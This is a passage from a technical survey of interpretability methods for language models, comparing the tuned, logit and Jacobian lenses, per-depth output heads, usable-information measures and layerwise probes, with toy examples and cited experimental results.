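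A direction can be important to both the lens and the model but affect them differently, for example by raising the probability of "dog" in the lens and "cat" in the model. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at each depth of Pythia-160M and replaced the hidden state's components along them with those from another text. They then compared the resulting changes in the lens's and the model's output distributions. The changes agreed more closely at later depths, and at every depth they agreed somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

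These experiments are good evidence that the tuned lens reads features that affect the model's output, but they don't show whether the words it produces describe the computation at that depth. For example, a feature that identifies a spider could strongly affect the outputs of both the model and the lens, even if the lens translated it directly into "eight".

### Calculating a map from derivatives

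The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, needs no training. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives: its entry in row i and column j gives the change in output i per unit of a very small change in input j. Here the input is a hidden state at depth ℓ and token position t, and the output is the final hidden state at t or at a later position t′. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and about 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

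J_ℓ = E[∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)], with t′ ≥ t.

The reading is then

softmax(W_U N(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Because each block adds its output to the residual stream, the derivative of h_L with respect to h_ℓ at a single position is the product of the terms I + ∂F_k/∂h_(k−1) for the blocks k after ℓ. If the later blocks' outputs did not depend on their inputs, every term would be I, so the average would also be I and the Jacobian lens would reduce to the logit lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which uses lenses to look for hidden behaviours added by fine-tuning, notes that the actual derivative depends on the prompt and position because the model is nonlinear. J_ℓ replaces these derivatives with their average.

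At depth 2 of the toy network, the only remaining block copies dimension 2 into dimension 1. The Jacobian captures this copy exactly, so the lens reads the product correctly. At depth 1, the derivative of the product with respect to either bit is +1 when both bits are +1, −1 when both are −1, and 0 when they differ. These derivatives average to zero over the four cases, so the lens returns even odds even though the bits completely determine the output. Even odds from the lens therefore don't mean that the later blocks don't use the hidden state.

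Including later positions helps the lens detect words that the model retrieves at one position and uses at a later one. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an invited review of the Anthropic work, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". A model may retrieve "basketball" at the word "Jordan", where it is an unlikely next word, and use it several tokens later. A lens restricted to the current position would tend to miss this. The review notes that lenses restricted this way did only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's own tests.

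The formula also lacks the constant term that a full linear approximation of the later blocks would need, like the tuned lens's b_ℓ, so we should not expect the Jacobian lens to reproduce the next-token distribution. It ranks words by how much the hidden state tends to promote them, now or later, across many contexts.

Gurnee and colleagues found the method fairly insensitive to details. On Sonnet 4.5 they usually stop at the second-to-last layer, because including the last block can add noise. With only ten prompts, the method found intermediate concepts better than both older lenses, and more prompts improved it modestly. Learning the translation requires one backward pass per hidden-state dimension for each prompt. After that, each reading takes a single matrix multiplication per layer.

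Researchers are still studying how well one average represents so many separate derivatives. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computes exact Jacobians from the middle block to the last in four open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, to compare individual matrices with their mean. Its 96 prompts include text in six languages, computer code and mathematics.

### Three ranges of depth

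Anthropic does not publish the number of layers in its models, so Gurnee and colleagues give depths as percentages. In Sonnet 4.5, readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the depth, they often show concepts that appear in neither the input nor the next token. In the last few layers, they show the next token instead.

In one test, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits and then copied a sentence about an old painting. While it was writing "crookedly", the readout from the middle layers was "orange" and sometimes "lemon", and from the final layers it was "edly", the rest of the word. In another test, Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The first intermediate result, 21, first ranked top at about 71% of the model's depth, and 42 did so about eight percentage points deeper. The answer, 49, ranked top only in the final layers.

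Several statistics change near the same boundaries. Around 38% of the way through the layers, readings start to concentrate on a few tokens, and the top token starts to persist from one position to the next. Agreement with the next token jumps near the final layer. These statistics all come from the lens, though, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers may hold information that an average derivative to a distant final layer can't recover.

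One experiment supports the first boundary without using the lens. The researchers blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". They then measured where each hidden state lay on the line between the states for the two unmixed names. In early layers, this position moved smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it stayed near one end or the other and switched abruptly between them. The model seems to treat its input differently from that depth on, but the result doesn't show that earlier layers contain nothing worth reading.

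### Whether a translator supplies the answer

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the tuned lens tends to skip to the answer. On a question that requires the model to identify Mars and then its colour, the Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in that order. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" but gave fragments of words at depths below 58%. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onward, and at some depths "Mars" appeared lower in its ranking, behind predictions of the output. They attribute this to the lens learning from early clues what kind of token will come next and reporting the most likely token of that kind.

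A small change to the toy network shows how training can produce this result. Suppose the marker's embedding has a fifth dimension containing a hint, +1 or −1, that no block uses. In the texts used to train the lens, the hint equals the product 90% of the time. A translator at depth 0 will learn to use the hint and give the matching answer a probability of about 89%, even though no block has yet combined the two bits. When the hint is wrong, the translator gives this high probability to the wrong answer, while the network still outputs the right one. The Jacobian lens gives both answers equal probability at depth 0, because changing the hint does not affect the output.

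The review makes the same argument about regression in general. A map fitted to later states captures what usually follows when the model represents basketball, so it picks up associated ideas that later blocks may compute. A derivative measures what would change if that concept were very slightly stronger. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because an average derivative also includes whatever the later blocks do consistently across contexts.

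To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, including two-step factual questions, translations, arithmetic and rhymes. They scored each lens by how highly it ranked the concept at the lens's best depth. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, with a modest lead over the logit lens on the two-step questions and a word-association set, and a substantial lead on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the association and rhyme sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

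The order changed when they instead measured agreement with the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens was best at every depth and the Jacobian lens was worst, diverging more than even the plain logit lens through most of the network. Neither ranking shows that one lens is better overall. A tuned lens is the natural choice for estimating the model's next token, but an early correct answer from it may be the translator's own prediction. The evidence is stronger for using the Jacobian lens to find intermediate steps, though most of that evidence comes from the group that developed it.

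Another result suggests that the problem comes from the training target rather than some detail of the tuned lens. The same researchers built a "template lens" for words that span several tokens by averaging hidden states from passages in which the word was about to appear. It recognised "photosynthesis", for which the Jacobian lens found only "phot". But it was also built from states that precede the word, and it sometimes jumped to the answer in early layers.

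### Swapping the concepts that a lens finds

Reading "spider" does not prove that the model uses it, so Gurnee and colleagues also changed the hidden states. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction associated with one token. To exchange two concepts, they place the directions for both tokens in a matrix V, calculate the hidden state's coordinates along them as c = V⁺h (V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V), and replace h with

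h + V(c′ − c),

where c′ is c with its two entries swapped. The rest of the hidden state doesn't change. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", exchanging "spider" for "ant" at every position changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the logit lens's or tuned lens's directions succeeded substantially less often on all three models. On the same questions, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept also changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence.

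The direction for "spider" might already contain part of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without a second step. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself at various depths. On Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percentage points earlier, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then determines how many legs it has.

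They also found the intermediate concept by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply it in different ways. 25 Jacobian-lens directions could reproduce only part of this average, accounting for 10% to 15% of its variance. Swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of 90 trials, while swapping the rest changed it in 28%. The lens identifies a small part of the hidden state that has a disproportionate effect on these answers.

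Whether the model uses a readable concept depends on the task. Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage that never named its language, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens regardless of the task that followed. Swapping it for "French" changed the famous author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap, so it must have had another representation of the language that the swap didn't change. In a broader test of 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the standard swap worked in 76 of 192 trials and a swap of double strength worked in 101. Most failures occurred where the original concept was weak in the lens before the swap.

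### Tests on open models

A self-described beginner compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2, mainly by how each ranked the model's own top next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 depths of GPT-2 small. On GPT-2 medium it did better at only 1 of 23 depths, where the two were practically equal, with median ranks of 221 and 220. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, so it isn't a failed replication of the claim about intermediate concepts.

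The Jacobian lens was still worse in a second test, which measured how well it predicted the tokens one to five places further on. The gap was 8 to 9 nats on the small model and 5 to 7 on the medium one. This result is harder to reconcile with the method's purpose, because averaging over later positions should help to predict those tokens.

The experiment averaged over 30 text sequences, and a repeat with 150 gave much the same result. Ten prompts were enough on Sonnet 4.5, so too little data is not an obvious explanation for the Jacobian lens's poor results. The experimenter wrote new code with AI assistance but checked it in two ways. Setting J_ℓ to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the calculated derivatives matched direct measurements. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the average rank at early depths from 8,320 to 408, but the Jacobian lens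 still did worse than the logit lens everywhere. The models are very small by current standards, and GPT-2 is unusually well suited to the logit lens. Neither test covered unspoken intermediate steps, which a model of this size may rarely compute.

The same project shows how much common tokens can inflate rank scores. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ made the Jacobian lens appear to win at 7 of 11 depths. But across all 60 prompts, its top-ranked tokens included only nine distinct ones, all filler such as commas and spaces.

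Larger open models give results closer to Anthropic's. *J-Space* (2026), a worked example published on Hugging Face, applied both lenses to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" from layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, followed by "eight" at layer 29. This is a single prompt, but the result fits the claim that the Jacobian lens can recover a concept several layers before the logit lens does.

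The invited review reports a broader replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts and leaving out the first four positions because their hidden states were unusually large. Similarities between the lens's directions at different depths again formed bands, but there were four or five, with less clear edges. The reviewers reproduced the translation results, both when reading concepts and when swapping them, and report success on misspelled words. They also counted word association as a success despite low scores, because their test accepted only one correct answer per prompt. The rhyme and arithmetic tests failed, and the reviewers thought their own errors or a weaker model might be the reason.

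The results on the two-step questions initially looked like a weak success, but the reviewers found that in every comparison, swapping the answer directly worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. They suspect that their questions were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be so closely related that changing one also changes the other. If so, a successful swap on these questions doesn't show that Qwen works out the country before the capital.

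## Freezing the early blocks and training an output head at each depth

The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all end with the model's own unembedding. Another approach freezes the blocks and trains a new output head at each depth to replace the unembedding. Each head's performance estimates how well the model could predict if it stopped after block ℓ, with an output layer suited to the hidden states there.

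Engineers who build early-exit models often work the same way. According to *Theoretical Guarantees for One-Shot Magnitude Pruning and Compute-Adaptive Early Exit* (2026), they usually avoid retraining a large model end to end and commonly train small heads on the frozen model instead.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the embedding and blocks 1 to ℓ of a trained model, and discard the blocks after ℓ.
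2. Attach a normalisation N_ℓ and a matrix W_ℓ with one row per vocabulary token, so that the prediction is q_ℓ = softmax(W_ℓ N_ℓ(h_ℓ)).
3. Train only N_ℓ and W_ℓ, either on the true next tokens or on the full model's distribution p.
4. Measure the average loss on text that the head has not seen.
5. Repeat for every depth from 0 to L, with the same data and number of steps.

Training a head takes little compute because it doesn't require running the later blocks or computing gradients through the earlier ones. In *EE-Tuning*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a head placed a quarter of the way through a 70-billion-parameter model in 120 GPU hours. Training a head doesn't change the blocks, so researchers can train the heads for all depths in a single run without one affecting another.

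Saving the hidden states to disk speeds up training further, since the blocks then run only once. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) could process about 100 images per second when running their network and 6,000 when reading saved states. For language models, this works best with small training sets. If each token's state is 4,096 two-byte numbers, the states for 65.5 million tokens would fill about 537 gigabytes per depth.

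A head trained on true next tokens estimates how predictable the text is from the hidden state, and it can learn regularities that the full model gets wrong. Training on p instead gives an estimate of how close the hidden state is to the model's own answer, including its mistakes. *SPAR-K* (2026), an early-exit method for models that produce speech, trains a separate head on p for each layer of a frozen model. *Future Lens* (2023) trained linear heads to predict the model's output at later positions from a single hidden state.

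Training a head at depth L also checks the training setup. The original unembedding already predicts well from the states at that depth, so if the new head ends with a much higher loss than the unembedding, its training was too short or its data too limited, and the heads at other depths may have the same problem.

The new head can also outperform the original, especially early in a model's training. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" to a version of Pythia-1B saved after 1,000 of its 143,000 training steps. Its own unembedding scored "is" above "are", but the unembedding from the end of training, applied to the same hidden state, scored "are" higher. Linear probes could also distinguish singular from plural subjects before the model's own output did. In such a case, the hidden state already contains the information, but the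 unembedding does not yet decode it correctly.

### Reading the loss curve

Let C_ℓ be the held-out cross-entropy of the head at depth ℓ. The gain from block ℓ is

g_ℓ = C_(ℓ−1) − C_ℓ.

Reducing the loss by g nats divides perplexity by e^g. If the loss falls from 4.5 to 3.5 over eight blocks, the average gain is 0.125 nats per block, and perplexity falls from 90 to 33. Another 1-nat reduction, from 3.5 to 2.5, lowers perplexity only from 33 to 12. Later blocks therefore look less productive on a plot of perplexity than on a plot of loss.

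The gain measures how much easier a block makes prediction for one kind of head. In the toy network that multiplies two bits, the best linear heads have losses of 0.69, 0.69, 0 and 0 at depths 0 to 3, which credits block 2 with the entire gain. With nonlinear heads the losses are 0.69, 0, 0 and 0, and block 1 gets all the credit. Yet the network fails if any of its three blocks is missing. (The trained heads can get closer to zero than the network's own loss of 0.018 because they can use larger weights than its unembedding.)

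Some blocks in a flat stretch of the curve may thus be preparing something the head can't yet decode. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which trains tuned-lens translators on models of up to 3 billion parameters, similarly warns that its curves measure how accessible the predictions are, not a layer's causal importance.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a definition of information that takes the choice of head into account. Let V be the family of heads that a researcher allows, and let f(h)(Y) be the probability that head f gives to the correct answer Y after reading h. Then

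H_V(Y|h) = inf over f in V of E[−log f(h)(Y)].

This is the lowest average loss that heads in V can reach or approach. Usable information is the improvement over heads that receive no input, written ∅:

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|h).

If V contains every possible function, these quantities become Shannon's conditional entropy and mutual information, the standard measures of uncertainty and shared information.

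Training produces one member of V, usually not the best. Apart from sampling error on the held-out text,

C_ℓ = H_V(Y|h_ℓ) + ε_ℓ, with ε_ℓ ≥ 0,

where ε_ℓ is the amount by which the trained head falls short. Every measured loss is therefore an upper bound on what the family could achieve. The gain is a difference between two upper bounds and isn't a bound on anything:

g_ℓ = H_V(Y|h_(ℓ−1)) − H_V(Y|h_ℓ) + (ε_(ℓ−1) − ε_ℓ).

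If early heads fall further short of their best than late heads do, the curve exaggerates what the blocks contribute.

Allowing a larger family of heads can only lower H_V, but it may raise the measured loss. Apart from the placement of the normalisation, a tuned lens is a linear head whose matrix has the form W_U A_ℓ, so a head with a free matrix should do at least as well. However, Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding took considerably more steps and larger batches than training a translator, and often ended with worse perplexity. Alain and Bengio point out that training a linear head on fixed states has no poor local minima, so the worse perplexity is likely due to too few steps or too little data. Xu and colleagues derived error bounds for estimating usable information from a sample. Halving these bounds typically takes about four times as much data, and they are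 wider for more complex families.

The definition also covers readers that need no training. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) measures usable information at each layer using the logit lens as the reader. Its curves show what the model's own unembedding can use, and a trained head could give different curves.

#### Why a block can help without adding information

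The full set of hidden states at depth ℓ is a fixed function of the full set at depth ℓ − 1. By the data processing inequality, a function of some data can't have more mutual information with another variable than the data itself has. The full set of embeddings therefore contains at least as much information about the next token as any later set of hidden states.

Usable information can rise from one block to the next, because a block can perform computations that the heads in V cannot. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. An encrypted message is as informative as the plain text to a reader with unlimited computing power, but an ordinary reader can use only the plain text. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the same measure to datasets, notes that computed features make existing information more usable but add no new information. In the toy network, the usable information for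 linear heads rises from 0 to 0.69 at block 2, although the two input bits determined the answer from the start.

The inequality doesn't apply to a single position, because the hidden state there also depends on states at earlier positions from the previous depth, so attention can bring in new information. In the toy network, block 1 brings both bits to a position whose embedding held neither. Most output heads read one position at a time, so their gains reflect both newly arrived information and information that has become easier to read.

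### Linear classifiers in image networks

Alain and Bengio trained a linear classifier on the frozen states at each depth of several image networks. For ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and has 16 residual blocks, the classifiers' error fell almost steadily:

| Depth (residual blocks) | Error on held-out images |
|---|---|
| 0 (the image itself) | 99% |
| 1 | 94% |
| 7 | 76% |
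| 8 | 77% |
| 13 | 51% |
| 14 | 41% |
| 16 | 31% |

The only rise came after the eighth block. Ordinary training requires only that the last layer suit a linear classifier, so the training objective did not require such regular improvement across the earlier layers.

Part of the decline in error could come from the later classifiers having more inputs. Alain and Bengio kept the classifiers small by reducing each channel of a layer's output to one number. ResNet-50 has 256 channels in its early blocks and 2,048 in its last, so the final classifier had eight times as many inputs as the first. But the error still fell from 77% to 51% between the eighth block and the thirteenth, where the number of channels stays at 1,024, so the extra inputs can't explain the whole decline. This problem doesn't arise in a transformer, because all its hidden states have the same length.

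They also used classifiers to find a fault that did not show up in the training loss. They built a network of 128 fully connected layers for recognising handwritten digits, which was too deep to train normally. It trained successfully after they added a connection that bypassed the first half, but classifiers at different depths showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half, even though its weights were not zero.

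Every block of a transformer has a bypass of this kind, the residual connection. An unused block would leave earlier information intact in the residual stream, so it would appear as a flat step in the loss curve. In the bypassed half of Alain and Bengio's network, by contrast, classifiers detected nothing useful. A flat step doesn't show that a block is unused, though, because block 1 of the toy network is essential and still produces one with linear heads.

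### Heads at every depth of a language model

He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, fitted a simple linear reader at every layer of models including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. They measured the share of variance it left unexplained, r_ℓ, and found that each layer reduced it by about the same factor:

r_ℓ ≈ ρ^(ℓ−1) r_1.

The correlation between log r_ℓ and the layer number was between −0.983 and −0.997. The paper concludes from this that all layers contribute equally to prediction, and that a model has half its overall capability at its midpoint.

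He and Su's reader predicts the next token's index, the number that identifies it in the vocabulary, and gives no probabilities for individual tokens. It treats tokens 500 and 501 as nearly the same answer even if the words have nothing in common, so a head that predicts actual tokens need not show equal gains from block to block. The measured gains are also small. For GPT-1, ρ, the ratio of unexplained variance from one block to the next, is about 0.993, so the unexplained variance falls by only about 7% across the model's 12 blocks. The pattern does come from training, however. In Pythia-1B it appeared only after about 8,000 steps, and before training the unexplained variance can rise with depth.

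Pan and colleagues trained full-vocabulary heads on Llama 2-Chat, a family of models from 2023 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They placed eight heads at equal intervals and trained them on 1.3 billion tokens. Deeper heads always had lower losses. Heads without normalisation often diverged in training or ended with high losses, and adding normalisation prevented this.

Some of Pan and colleagues' early exits scored higher on benchmarks than the complete model. One explanation is that the early exits correctly answered some questions that later blocks got wrong. Pan and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that Meta had fine-tuned the complete models for chat, which can lower benchmark scores, while the new heads were trained only on ordinary text. In that case, the advantage would come from the heads' training data rather than their depth.

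*The Generalization Ridge* (2025) reports a curve with a different shape. It estimates that the mutual information between hidden states and the correct answer peaks in the middle layers and then declines. This is possible because a block can overwrite what a single position holds. But Xu and colleagues note that Shannon information is notoriously hard to estimate for high-dimensional data. A head's loss also measures something other than mutual information, so the two kinds of curve don't directly contradict each other.

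Heads are much smaller when a task has few possible answers. *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference* (2026) attaches a classifier with one hidden layer of 256 units to every layer of a model. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, such a classifier has about a million parameters, while a linear head over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 131 million. Next-token heads are more general but need far more training data.

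### A large head with little data

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) trained output heads on scarce data, attaching them to three blocks of Mistral 7B, a 32-block model from 2023. Each head started as a copy of the model's final normalisation and unembedding, so before training it was equivalent to the logit lens. Salfati trained each head for 500 steps on about 8,000 tokens, then measured how often its top token matched the full model's.

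| Exit after | Copied head | Trained head | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 15 | 5.5% | 30.2% | 24.7 |
| Block 23 | 19.6% | 40.4% | 20.8 |
| Block 27 | 33.7% | 49.4% | 15.7 |

Salfati concludes that the intermediate states contain information relevant to the prediction, but in a form the final head wasn't trained to use. The increases in agreement and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens are both consistent with this. But a head can also increase its agreement by favouring common tokens, as the constant term in a tuned lens can, and the figures don't separate the two effects.

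The head has 131 million weights but was trained on only 8,192 tokens, or about 16,000 weights per token. A 4,096 × 4,096 translator has about 17 million parameters. Belrose and colleagues trained their translators on 65.5 million tokens, which would be about four tokens per parameter at this size. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, Pan and colleagues had about eight tokens for each entry of a head's output matrix.

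Most of the vocabulary was also missing from the training text. Even if all 8,192 training tokens had been different, about three quarters of the 32,000 vocabulary entries would never have been a correct answer. Training on true next tokens only lowers the scores of such entries, so the head can't learn from this text when to predict them and has to rely on the weights copied from the original.

If the 30.2% figure holds on new text, linear heads can match the model at least that often after block 15, even if this head was undertrained. We can conclude little from the other 69.8%, because a better-trained head might match many of those predictions too. Undertraining also makes comparisons between depths unreliable. A copied head starts near a good solution at block 27 and far from one at block 15, so short training probably leaves the earlier head further from its best, which makes the blocks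 between them seem to contribute more than they do.

With longer training, the result at block 15 levelled off near 30%, which Salfati took as evidence that about 30% of tokens are easy to predict. A later run used 866,000 tokens and 10,000 steps on three models and reached 35% to 53%, leading Salfati to attribute the plateau to a lack of data. However, that run also changed the blocks through LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights, so it can't show how much a better head alone would have raised the result with the blocks frozen.

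The small amount of training data may also explain why early exit worked poorly here. Stopping at the first Mistral head whose confidence passed 95% reduced computation by 6.4% but raised perplexity from 11.3 to 15.6. Pan and colleagues trained on 160,000 times as many tokens and made generation 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, with comparable benchmark scores. The studies used different models and measures of quality, so the comparison is only suggestive.

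### Rebuilding the blocks one at a time

Training a head on frozen blocks leaves the model's blocks unchanged. In *Trust, but Verify*, Eamaz, Yeganegi and Soltanalian (2026) instead build a low-compute replacement for the blocks and use it as a baseline for the original model's training. They call this layerwise peeling.

The experimenters first record the trained model's hidden states on a small set of text. They then fit a new block so that its output matches one of the recorded states, freeze it, and fit the next block on top. When the stack is complete, they train an output head on it with the usual next-token loss. If the replacement has a lower loss than the original model, the original training failed to find a solution that a simple method could reach.

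The new blocks need not copy the old ones in order. Eamaz and colleagues found that two new blocks imitating the model's states after blocks 1 and 4 had a lower training loss after 15 epochs, or passes through the data, than a complete four-block model. They also fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, which has 26 blocks, while restricting many of its weights to two or three possible values. In one run, the best replacement had 23 of its 26 blocks imitate the final state directly, and they concluded that most intermediate blocks were effectively redundant for that dataset.

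This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The new blocks learn to imitate states that the original 26 blocks produced, so the result shows that a different stack can reproduce the original's output on a limited set of text, not that the original could work without its middle blocks. The plots also favour the replacements, because at each epoch they show the lowest loss that a replacement has reached so far. On held-out text, one five-block replacement for OpenLLaMA-3B did about as well as the full model and sometimes better, which is stronger evidence that a short stack was enough for this data.

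### What the head learns by itself

Researchers can vary the head's size to find out how much it contributes to a low loss, which makes the loss easier to interpret. The figures below are for a model with Mistral 7B's dimensions.

| Reader | Trainable parameters | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0 | nothing |
| New normalisation, original unembedding | 4,096 | rescales each dimension |
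| Translator, original unembedding | 17 million | moves information between directions |
| New normalisation and output matrix | 131 million | learns separate weights for each token |
| The same with a feed-forward part in front | 307 million | combines features nonlinearly |
| The same with a complete block in front | 349 million | also brings in information from other positions |

*Tuning Language Models by Mixture-of-Depths Ensemble* (Luo and Specia, 2024) uses a new normalisation with the original unembedding for the last few layers of Llama models, but it also tunes the blocks. Pan and colleagues compared the three largest kinds of head in the table at eight depths of the 13-billion-parameter model, and each increase in head size lowered the loss. When a nonlinear head does much better than a linear one at the same depth, the hidden state holds useful information that later blocks may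 still have to process. A head with its own attention is harder to interpret, because it can collect information from other positions that has not yet reached the position it reads.

#### Baselines from the input

A head with no input can learn only how common each token is, and its loss estimates H_V(Y|∅). A head at depth 0 receives the current token's embedding and learns which tokens tend to follow that token. Any improvement by deeper heads over the depth-0 head must come from the blocks.

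Subtracting the depth-0 loss can understate that improvement. He and Su found that deeper states become worse at identifying the current token, so a state may gain information from the context and lose some that the embedding held. *Conditional probing* (2021) avoids this by giving the head both vectors:

I_V(h_ℓ → Y | h_0) = H_V(Y|h_0) − H_V(Y|h_0, h_ℓ).

A researcher trains the same kind of head twice, once on the embedding and h_ℓ together and once with zeros in place of h_ℓ. The difference in loss shows how much h_ℓ improves the head's predictions over the embedding alone.

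Comparisons between different kinds of text need an upper reference point as well. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies and probed them for the studies' total precision. On a new type of data, the share of variance the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The best score possible from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the score possible from simple inputs rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 78% of the range between those two scores on the original data and 82% on the new data, so its lower raw score doesn't show that the hidden states had become less informative.

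Nobody knows the best possible loss on natural text, but the full model's loss, C_L, can serve as a practical reference. The fraction (C_0 − C_ℓ)/(C_0 − C_L) is the share of the model's total improvement over the embedding that is available at depth ℓ. This makes it easier to compare kinds of text that differ in predictability, such as computer code and fiction.

#### Random blocks

Untrained blocks can make a head's task easier too. In a digit-recognition network with random weights, Alain and Bengio's classifiers had 8% error on the input and 2% on deeper layers, because random nonlinear combinations of the input gave the linear classifier additional features to use. Running the frozen-block procedure on a randomly initialised copy of the model shows how much of the curve comes from the architecture alone.

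*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compared six frozen blocks of Gemma 4 31B with six frozen random blocks of the same width. The error on a copying task was 0.18 with the Gemma blocks and about 0.30 with the random ones. On addition, the errors were 0.21 and 0.38. The largest gap, 0.25 against about 0.48, was on a cellular automaton in which each cell's next value depends on whether its two neighbours differ, the same operation as the toy network's multiplication. With random blocks, the training loss on this task stayed near 0.693, the loss from giving both values equal probability. The study ran each condition only two to six times.

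Random blocks do much better if the embeddings are trained. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), models with frozen random blocks and trained embeddings and unembeddings solved four algorithmic tasks perfectly. Training only the embeddings or only the unembeddings was generally not enough. Trained embeddings can encode the input in a form that random blocks happen to process usefully, so a test of the original blocks should keep the embeddings frozen.

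*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) shows how much training the embeddings can affect the results. The study compared how well models with pretrained blocks and models with random ones identified who did what to whom in a sentence. When the embeddings could be trained, pretrained blocks led by 12 to 19 points on F1, an accuracy score out of 100. When all but one token's embedding was frozen, the lead in the two larger models shrank to 3 or 4 points.

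The random copy should also keep the original's trained embeddings if the aim is to isolate the blocks. *No Training Required* (2019) tested random sentence encoders on ten tasks and found that pretrained word embeddings scored 5.4 points higher on average than random ones. If the copy's embeddings were also random, the difference in scores between the original and the copy would include the contribution of the trained embeddings as well as that of the trained blocks.

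#### Training budgets

Training every head for the same number of steps isn't enough to make them comparable, because some start closer to their best loss than others. Pan and colleagues tested this by starting some heads from copied weights and others from random ones. The copied heads had much lower losses early in training, especially at deeper exits, but by the end the gaps were marginal. If they had stopped training early, the shape of the loss curve across depths would have depended on the starting weights.

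Plotting held-out loss against training-set size for each depth reveals undertraining. If the difference between two depths keeps shrinking as the data grow, undertraining accounts for part of it. Overfitting needs a separate check. He et al. trained their probes on random numbers instead of hidden states, so that any success would come from the classifier fitting unrelated inputs.

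## Probing for particular kinds of information

Output heads and lenses show how a hidden state bears on the model's next token. Researchers who want to find something else, such as a word's grammatical role or a speaker's expertise, train a probe, which is a small classifier that maps frozen hidden states to labels for one property. The researcher chooses the property and supplies the labels. A linear probe for parts of speech, for example, takes the hidden state at a word and calculates

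softmax(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ),

where A_ℓ has one row for each tag. With 45 tags and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, it has about 184,000 parameters, far fewer than an output head for the whole vocabulary. To compare depths, the researcher trains one probe per depth on the same labelled examples, with the same settings, and measures accuracy on examples that none of the probes has seen.

A vocabulary reader can miss a property that a probe finds easily. In the toy network that multiplies two bits, a linear probe recovers the bit a at depths 1, 2 and 3, but the logit lens never shows it because the unembedding doesn't read dimension 3. More generally, Kongmanee (2025) argues in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement* that a layer may contain the answer even when its logit-lens readings are poor, and that high probe accuracy is often too easy to achieve, especially on simple tasks with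 large hidden states. Interventions are needed to test whether the model uses the information a probe finds.

### The order of processing in BERT

The best-known layerwise probing result concerns BERT, a 2018 transformer trained mainly to fill in missing words. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT processes text in the same order as traditional language software, which identifies parts of speech, then grammatical structure, then who did what to whom. They trained probes for eight tasks on a frozen 24-block version of BERT. Each probe received only the hidden states of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

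Their first measure lets a probe read all depths at once, through the weighted sum

h = γ Σ s_ℓ h_ℓ.

The weights s_ℓ are positive, add up to 1, and are learned together with the probe and the overall scale γ. The centre of gravity, Σ ℓ s_ℓ, is the average depth the probe draws on.

The second measure, cumulative scoring, uses a series of probes. The first reads only the embedding, the next can mix depths 0 and 1, and so on. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement in score from adding depth ℓ, the expected layer is

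Σ ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ,

with both sums starting at ℓ = 1. This estimates how many blocks a typical example needs, leaving out examples that the embedding alone resolves.

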